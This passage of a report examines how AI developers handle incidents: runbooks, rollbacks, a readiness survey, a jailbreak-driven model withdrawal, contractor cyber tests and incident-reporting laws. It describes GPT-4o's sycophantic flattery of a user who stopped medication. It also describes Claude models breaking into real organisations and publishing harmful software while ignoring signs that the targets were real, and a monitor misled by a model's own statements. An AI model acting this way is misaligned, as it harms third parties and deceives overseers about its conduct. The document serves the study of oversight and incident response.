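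O'Brien and colleagues gave unusual attention to customers. A hospital or power company that relies on a model needs a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and they recommended that developers specify it in their contracts. Many service contracts also guarantee a minimum level of availability. O'Brien and colleagues recommended an exception for emergencies, because otherwise a developer could be under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

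They also suggested ways to share the power to shut a model down. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull an Andon cord to stop the line. Amazon lets customer-service staff remove a product from sale after reports of defects. A company can also let software act alone when a person would be too slow.

Another of their invented scenarios combines automatic and human decisions. Shortly after 1 a.m., a model developing a new drug for one user starts hijacking other users' requests to gain more computing power. Customers receive irrelevant answers and complain. When the share of bad answers passes a fixed limit, software cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. analysts have found signs of hacking but not the cause. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the response team's leader consults the written plan and shuts down the model without them.

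The team leader can do this because somebody decided in advance that a shutdown should not wait for executives who are asleep. The automatic limit is harder to set. If it is too low, the software will cut off customers needlessly, and executives may demand its removal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low limits for mild actions, such as filtering, and high limits for drastic ones, such as shutdown.

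They also worried that commercial success would make companies less willing to withdraw a model. Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use would cost far more, and the developer could lose those customers to a less cautious competitor.

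### The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance

CoSAI, the industry coalition, published guidance in October 2025 with phases similar to those of O'Brien and colleagues but more detail for the people on call. Each runbook should describe the kind of incident, how staff will detect it and judge its severity, the steps to contain it and repair the system, and what to tell people. CoSAI recommends approving the wording of messages in advance so that nobody has to draft one from scratch during an incident.

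The right way to contain an incident depends on how the product works. For a simple chatbot, CoSAI suggests stricter filters. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, staff should also reset its memory, because harmful material may remain there. If it looks up answers in a collection of documents, they should isolate the suspect documents. For an agent, they should disable tools and check that it has no more access than it needs.

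CoSAI tells responders to copy the evidence before they contain the incident. This is more important with AI than with most software, because repeating a question may not reproduce the harmful answer. The record should therefore include the exact answer, the model version and the system prompt in use at the time.

The guidance includes sample runbooks that software can partly carry out. One deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. Software first checks for known forms of the attack. It then follows one of three routes, depending on where the instructions came from:

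- If they came from the user, it suspends the session and asks a person to review it.
- If they came from a web page or document, it filters or removes that material.
- If they came from the agent's own settings, it takes the agent offline.

On every route, it alerts the security team and records the event.

CoSAI also recommends a quarterly discussion exercise, regular practice at restoring backups, and hands-on drills in which staff contain a simulated incident and time themselves.

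The main weakness of this guidance is its focus on attackers. All six of CoSAI's sample runbooks concern attacks, although its list of incident types also includes harmful answers to innocent questions and agents that do unexpected things, such as closing the curtains when somebody says "thanks". The runbooks would have given OpenAI little help in April 2025, when the company's own training had made GPT-4o harmful.

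### A sample runbook

Marlow might write this runbook for the kind of incident it had in April, when its assistant congratulated people for giving up prescribed medicine.

Runbook: the assistant encourages dangerous medical choices

- Trigger: Investigators confirm three such conversations in one day.
- Commander: The on-call investigator opens the incident at severity 2. The on-call infrastructure engineer takes command within 30 minutes.
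- First actions:
  1. Save the conversations, the system prompt and the model's version number.
  2. Stop all other releases.
  3. Call the on-call safety adviser and lawyer.
  4. Add a warning about medical advice to the system prompt. Try it on 1% of conversations for 15 minutes, then apply it to all of them.
  5. If dangerous answers continue, block the subject within two hours of opening the incident.
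  6. Prepare a rollback while steps 4 and 5 are under way.
- Approval limits: The commander may change the system prompt, block a subject and remove tools. Only the chief technology officer or a named deputy may approve a rollback or withdrawal. If neither answers within an hour, the commander may withdraw the model temporarily.
- Exit condition: Researchers get no dangerous answer in 300 attempts at the reported questions, and investigators confirm fewer than three new cases on each of the next seven days.

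Stopping other releases prevents a well-meaning colleague from changing the system during the response, as Malcolm did in Google's story. Engineers prepare the rollback early because it may take many hours, and the commander can cancel it if the milder steps work.

The runbook requires 300 safe answers in a row because a model that still gave a dangerous answer 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing. A clean result therefore makes a failure rate of 1% or higher unlikely, but it can't rule out a lower rate. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous and people asked 100,000 such questions a day, Marlow's assistant would give about 100 dangerous answers daily, so the runbook also requires a week of watching real conversations.

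### The GPT-4o sycophancy incident

OpenAI's most public rollback followed the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of honesty. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports of the model's answers. When one user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

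OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the sycophancy to reward signals, the scores used in training to mark which of a model's answers are good. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

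Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to try the model and compared it with the old version on a small number of users. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. The company had tests for some other bad behaviour, such as deception, but used them mainly to track its general progress. It had no tests for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour prohibited it.

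OpenAI had good results and satisfied users, and the only sign of a problem was that some expert testers felt uneasy about the update. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI had some reason to release the update despite its testers' unease. It had released five major updates of this kind in less than a year, and a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. But a vague warning can be reason enough to investigate, even if it may not justify cancelling a release. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days, asked the testers what was bothering them and written a test for it.

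OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early reactions for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback. It took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

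OpenAI sensibly applied the quick, partial remedy before the slower, complete one. The system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

The rollback took one of the four days between the full release and the full repair. Staff spent more than half of those four days working out that they had a serious problem, so an earlier decision to roll back would have helped more than a faster rollback. A trigger like Marlow's could have prompted that decision on Saturday, once investigators had confirmed a few conversations in which ChatGPT praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI had also made the problem harder for outsiders to report by not announcing the update prominently, because it expected the changes to be subtle. Many users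 would not have known that anything had changed.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions even when the user comparisons looked good, which addresses the mistake it made in April. But OpenAI didn't name anyone who could invoke the new rule, so a worried tester might still have to persuade the same managers. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the April update, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had made the changes it promised.

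### What companies say about their readiness

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has asked AI companies directly about their emergency plans. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), companies could tick any of five measures:

- the ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, successfully tested in the past year
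- the ability to tighten safeguards or remove features worldwide, also tested in the past year
- at least one full live emergency drill in the past year
- a written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour line of communication with the relevant government agencies

The institute repeated the question in 2026.

| Company | Answer in 2025 | Answer in 2026 |
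|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ticked none of the five and described its arrangements in its own words | Nearly the same text |
| Z.ai | Ticked all five | Ticked all five |
| Anthropic | Referred to its published policies | Referred to its published policies |
| Google DeepMind | Left the question blank | Left the question blank |
| xAI | Left the question blank | Did not return the survey |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Left the question blank |

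OpenAI said that it had escalation thresholds and on-call rotations, and that it could quickly roll back models worldwide and restrict what they do. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, appears to be the best prepared company in the table, although it had no published safety framework as of mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents.

A blank answer doesn't mean a company is unprepared, because the survey was optional and the institute planned to publish the answers. A tick is also weak evidence, because a company could truthfully tick the box for a drill that was easy or went badly. Z.ai ticked statements the institute had written, and gave no dates, timings or results for its drill or test rollback.

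Z.ai's 12-hour rollback also applies only to model copies on its own servers. The company releases the weights of many of its models, including GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face's investigators used, and has no control over copies like theirs.

OpenAI cited the GPT-4o incident in both years as proof that its rollback worked. That is better evidence than a ticked box because the rollback happened in public and under pressure. But it took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the institute's first option. The rollback was also more than a year old when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on 3 June.

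Surveys are weakest at showing whether people use the procedures they have. OpenAI reported having escalation thresholds in both years. Its second set of answers appeared in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, to which weak escalation contributed. The answers may still have been accurate, since a company can have a threshold that staff don't apply when an alert comes in.

### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5

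Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A small group of trusted partners in cyber defence received Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak.

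Anthropic could not restrict the models as the order required because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the government had not told it to cut off.

Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute (Willison, 2026). He lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order reached Anthropic. In the error message, Anthropic recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so customers had a fallback. Willison's log covers only one account, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

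Anthropic also depended on the cloud companies through which customers can reach its models. LBC reports that Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". A runbook for withdrawing a model therefore needs a phone number at each of these companies that someone will answer outside business hours.

This fast withdrawal is good evidence that Anthropic can remove a model when it has to. But the conditions were favourable, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, as long as Galactica, and few businesses could have come to rely on it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how losing the models still frustrated customers in the technology and security industries. Some of these customers use such models to find and fix weaknesses in software, so withdrawing a model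 on security grounds can also take a tool away from defenders.

The episode is much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would withdraw a model voluntarily. The company obeyed a legal order it thought was wrong. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If that is right, the jailbreak added little danger, and Anthropic's staff would have had no good reason to withdraw the model.

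People disagree about whether the company could have avoided the order, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak and that he "refused". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also quotes a person briefed on Amodei's conversations, who disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. The jailbreak may not have been the only issue. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to an earlier Mythos model.

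Restoring the models took far longer than removing them. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which Anthropic has promised to reduce. The company eventually solved the problem with a better filter, one of the milder options. But a new filter takes time to train and test, and withdrawing the model can protect the public in the meantime.

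Anthropic drew another lesson, which was that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to use in an attack
- how easily other people could find it

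A shared scale would help on-call staff judge whether a jailbreak is "severe", a term Anthropic's 2025 policy left undefined. It might also help them explain to officials why one jailbreak needs an immediate response while another can wait.

Anthropic also promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels through which people report jailbreaks. For the most severe class, it said it would begin putting preliminary protections in place immediately after confirming the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Almost any company would act in that situation. The harder cases are jailbreaks that have not yet caused damage, and Anthropic set no deadline for confirming their severity.

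## Incidents involving outside contractors: Anthropic's cyber evaluations

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model on its own servers or could call the cloud companies that did. AI developers have less control over work they share with the firms they hire to test, host and monitor their models. When that work goes wrong, two companies with separate managers and records have to respond together.

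In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests that the contractor Irregular had built. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until Anthropic searched its old records months later.

### Why shared work is harder to protect

Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, hires a firm called Corran to test whether a new model can break into a company's network. Corran builds an imitation network for the model to attack. Without checking with each other, Marlow's engineers assume that Corran has cut the network off from the internet, and Corran's engineers assume that Marlow wants it connected because real attackers use the internet.

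Having two companies involved could make such a mistake less likely. If each tested the network carefully and caught 90% of unwanted connections, only 1% would get past both. But if each company relaxes because the other is also checking, and so catches only half, a quarter will get past both. A single careful company would miss just 10%. (These figures assume that the two companies make independent mistakes.)

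The evidence may also be split, with Marlow recording what the model wrote and Corran recording the network traffic. An engineer at Corran who sees the model contact an outside website may not know that Marlow told the model it was offline. Marlow's investigators know this but can't see the traffic, and Corran may hesitate to share it because Corran also works for Marlow's competitors.

Nobody commands both teams, either. Marlow's incident commander can order her own engineers to stop the model, but she can only ask Corran to save its logs and close the connection. If Corran has nobody on call at the weekend, she has to wait.

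The two companies could settle most of this in their contract. It would specify who tests the connection before each run, who may stop a run, which records each side can see, and how soon each must tell the other about a problem.

### Three break-ins

Irregular is a startup that tests AI models for several leading developers. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that it uses outside partners because they provide an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than it could build alone.

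The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into another machine and retrieves hidden information. Like OpenAI with ExploitGym, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it normally adds to released models. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude could access the internet.

Anthropic identified three incidents, each involving a different model. In the most serious, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and in four separate runs Claude broke into the real company and reached a database. In another, Claude published harmful software on a public website, and 15 outside systems ran it before the site removed it about an hour later. In the third, Claude could not reach its fictional target, looked for alternatives online and broke into an unrelated company. It used basic techniques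 throughout, such as exploiting weak passwords.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A fourth incident, the oldest now known, takes place |
| April | The oldest of the three incidents disclosed in July takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its records, finds suspicious runs and stops all cyber evaluations |
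| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Anthropic discovers the January incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces new rules for outside testers |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and revises its explanation |

Anthropic did not give the exact day in April, so the oldest of the three incidents could have gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days (12 to 16 weeks). Once staff searched the records, they found all three in about a day. The January incident went unnoticed for at least 26 weeks and perhaps as many as 35.

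Staff could find the incidents so quickly in July because the evidence was already in Anthropic's files. The company later admitted that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally used software to review only a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10% would have had a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

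Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, so someone monitoring the runs live would have had plenty of time to intervene. Experts quoted in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* said that somebody watching could have noticed the internet connection and stopped the test.

Anthropic responded quickly after 23 July, except in notifying the organisations its models had broken into. It took three days, including a weekend, to contact them, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach one. The two it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. OpenAI, by contrast, told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection. Anthropic's three days added little to the three months that had already passed, but Claude had extracted login credentials, and the victims could not replace them until somebody told them about the theft.

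Anthropic notified Irregular four days after stopping its own tests. Irregular's other customers could have been using the same faulty environment in the meantime. Irregular says it resolved the problem before 30 July, and neither company reports any harm from the delay. Even so, a developer's contractor should be among the first it notifies, because only the contractor can warn its other customers.

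According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. Irregular's mistake affected three competing developers, and none is known to have noticed it at the time.

### Who was supposed to check?

Anthropic said that neither company had known the connection was open, and attributed it to a "misunderstanding" with its partner. It listed several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet before the runs began and having both companies read the records more thoroughly.

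Irregular gives a broadly similar account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It says the internet access was unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access because real attackers go online. This may help explain how the mistake lasted so long, since an engineer who found an open connection in one of these tests could reasonably have thought it was intentional.

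Neither company said in these accounts who was responsible for checking. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with the customer. That would address a misunderstanding if someone then compares the document with the actual network.

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which must have made the incidents harder to catch. If one run can take more than a day, little time remains to read its log before the results are due. Irregular also points out that the logs are hard to monitor because nearly everything in them looks like an attack, and ordinary security software would flag activity the developer had requested. By its count, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

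But software can check whether an attack is aimed at the right target. In the test with the shared name, Irregular had given the models the internal addresses of their fictional target. A monitor with a list of those addresses could have raised an alert whenever a model contacted any other machine, without judging whether the activity was malicious.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good rule for preventing a repeat because it keeps staff from waiting for the contractor to act. Anthropic also has more power than Irregular to insist on changes, since it can refuse to supply a model. But Anthropic cannot rebuild Irregular's environments by itself. And because it declined to divide the blame, outsiders could not tell which company had skipped which check. Other developers would need to know this before writing their own contracts.

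Irregular's account has attracted more criticism. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that the account gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria for outsiders to check them. Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred. It described its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios.

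Woodward also found that Irregular explained the shared name in three ways: it blamed "human oversight", said that the real website was not widely known, and warned that new websites can appear after a test has been written. Irregular proposed checking the names repeatedly, but this mainly helps with new websites. If an engineer overlooked an existing website, Irregular needs a better first check.

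The Record contrasted this with a report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. The institute disclosed the number of incidents and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. Irregular could have given a count and dates without revealing many secrets, though the comparison is a little unfair because it has customers' secrets to protect and may face legal claims.

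Globes reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are continuing to work with Irregular. Semafor's source said Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them.

### What a search of old records can find

Anthropic found its incidents retrospectively, by searching saved records for a problem its staff had not previously known to look for. It began the search two days after OpenAI's announcement and urged other developers to do the same. Such a search is valuable after another company's disclosure because it can reveal whether the same problem has already occurred at a developer's own company.

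In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search for every cyber test in which Claude could have reached the internet. The agents missed a batch of tests, which staff came across in August while gathering records for METR. The batch included the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. If METR had not been about to examine the records, Anthropic might have taken longer to learn that its first search was incomplete.

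Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including many from tests and training runs unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million records, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

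This is fairly reassuring about the scale of the problem, but finding four known incidents is a small test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The staff also knew about those four beforehand, so they could design the search with them in mind.

An AI reviewer can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's chain of thought after a run. The monitor missed the incident with the harmful software because it accepted Claude's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. METR had the same difficulty when it used AI models to analyse the OpenAI agents' logs. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A better search would have one reviewer look only at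 the model's actions and the machines it contacted, not its explanation.

Searching only for successful break-ins can miss close calls. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found several faults in its test environments that models had used without compromising anything outside them. With a more capable model or worse luck, these faults might have led to harm.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* highlights the cost of the search. Few developers could afford one this large. Companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it, so a company that never searches its records may have less to report than one that does.

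### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Records of a run show what a model did and wrote, but they don't establish why it acted that way. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that Claude had been told it was offline and had attacked real systems believing they were part of the exercise. The company was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

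In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thought the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could do harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The company reached this view by experiment. Researchers took each piece of evidence that Claude Mythos 5 had encountered during the harmful software incident and showed it separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

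Researchers also restarted the run from intermediate points and changed what the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that it might be, but didn't noticeably change what it did. It gave up its planned route only when told unambiguously that the target was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The newest model had decided to stop, but when researchers restarted that run, it continued its attack more often than not. Anthropic could therefore infer very little about the model's usual behavior from the one good outcome, which had seemed like stronger evidence.

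Anthropic said it kept its first analysis short so it could disclose the incidents quickly. Speed was the right priority because the affected organisations needed the facts at once, but nobody needed an explanation of Claude's motives within a week. A company in this position can publish the timeline and the damage immediately, and wait to explain the cause until researchers have tested the explanation.

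### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It had also paused some training, but only in the trial-and-error learning environments it considered riskier. Those pauses lasted several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

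Anthropic also built a classifier to provide the live monitoring that had been missing in the spring. It checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

In the same post, Anthropic reported moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The reorganisation was not a reaction to the incidents. It dates from April, when the company decided that its defences were not keeping pace with its models, and most teams had met their goals by early summer. Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Claude was breaking into other people's systems from a contractor's systems while this work was under way.

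Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow a set of rules:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model itself look for ways out of the environment first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere.
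- State which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

The first rule would probably have prevented all four incidents. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

Anthropic also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but a claim that the model has no internet access would be false and may lead it to treat real systems as imitations.

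A later experiment supports this change. In November, Anthropic put its models in deliberately weak test environments with something useful just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent models went or looked outside in 21–32% of cases, but in only about 2% or less when their instructions described the environment and its rules. The experiment used routine tasks, whereas the incidents occurred in long runs in which Claude was supposed to attack something. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its limits during the replayed incident, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three steps earlier. Clear instructions at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore not be enough, so developers still need the closed connection and the live monitor.

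In its published rules, Anthropic says that someone should verify before every evaluation that the connection is closed, but it doesn't specify whether that person works for Anthropic or the contractor, a question that arose in the spring. It also doesn't say whose staff receive the alert when a monitor ends a run. Anthropic may have settled both points privately with each partner. If it hasn't, Anthropic and a contractor could again each assume that the other is doing the check.

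### METR's investigation

Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, and by September the two had signed an agreement. It gives METR access to records from before and after the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and METR and Anthropic can extend it. Its terms are much broader than those OpenAI set for its outside investigators.

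CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents under the terms of the broader access it granted METR in October. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly. If the same terms apply to the investigation of the four incidents, readers should at least learn when METR thinks a redaction hides something important.

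METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December. It has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's own risk report, and a November study covered how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research. Nearly everything known about the incidents so far comes from Anthropic and Irregular.

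According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks such an investigation should establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether its training was to blame. These are mostly questions about the model, and METR has the expertise to answer them.

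To find out how Anthropic and Irregular came to disagree about whether a network was connected to the internet, investigators would have to compare what each company's engineers had been told about the setup, what they checked and what they assumed. When Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, it mentioned access to its own records and employees but not to Irregular's, so METR may need Irregular's consent to hear from the people who built the tests.

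## Reporting incidents to governments, victims and the public

Anthropic opened its records to METR and OpenAI published a technical report, though either company could have disclosed much less. Laws in several US states and the European Union now require developers to tell governments about some incidents, usually within days. But these laws cover a narrow range of events, and California officials concluded that their state's law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

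### The deadlines

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires "frontier developers" to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

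New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version copies some of California's key definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the company is headquartered (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). It also requires an early warning within 24 hours when there is imminent danger. This warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

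Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's but add independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An auditor with access to a company's records might find an incident that the company failed to report. California now regulates who may audit AI companies, but according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, it doesn't require an audit.

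The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code replaces that phrase with numbers:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

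The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's own reporting duty is in force, and the European Commission has had the power to fine companies since 2 August 2026 |
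| First report | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident happened, or learning facts that make this reasonable to believe | Learning that the model was involved |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

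California's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million, so a single penalty is always less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

### What a response team has to settle

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define "discovering". Suppose a monitor raises an alert on Monday, an investigator confirms on Wednesday that a model deceived its developer, and the lawyers conclude on Friday that this was a critical safety incident. The 15 days could run from any of those days. City & State (2025) interprets California's law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely happened, which gives a company more time if it investigates slowly. In New York, the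 reporting period could start when an investigator has a well-founded suspicion, before any executive has heard of the problem.

Marlow, the invented developer, could avoid the argument by counting reporting deadlines from when an investigator confirms the facts, regardless of how lawyers later classify them. On-call staff would then have to record when they learned each fact.

On California's short form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved its own internal use of the model. New York's form requires the same information, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Explaining why the incident qualifies takes the most work because it depends on evidence. Responders already save the model's outputs before changing anything. They should also keep the alerts, records of when people read them and the messages in which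 staff decided what to do, because the authorities may later ask what the company knew and when. Many companies delete internal messages automatically, so a lawyer has to stop the deletion early.

Staff then have to classify the incident separately under each law. In Marlow's April incident, the assistant congratulated users for giving up prescribed medicine, and one of them was hospitalized. In California, an injury is reportable only if it results from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or a catastrophe. An assistant that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery is hard to describe as out of control, so Marlow probably doesn't have to report the incident there. But if the user lives in the EU, Marlow must report serious harm to health within 15 days of learning of the model's part in it. The incident commander finishes her post-mortem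 four days before that deadline so the lawyers can use it.

SB 53 also doesn't specify who must sign an incident report. The incident commander knows the facts but is busy and may not have authority to speak for the company, and an executive who has that authority may not know the facts. Signing carries some risk because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. At Marlow, the incident commander confirms the timeline, and the head of legal or a named deputy signs the report. The same person must sign any decision not to report and give reasons, because otherwise the company could miss a deadline without anyone having decided not to report.

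### Applying the rules to OpenAI

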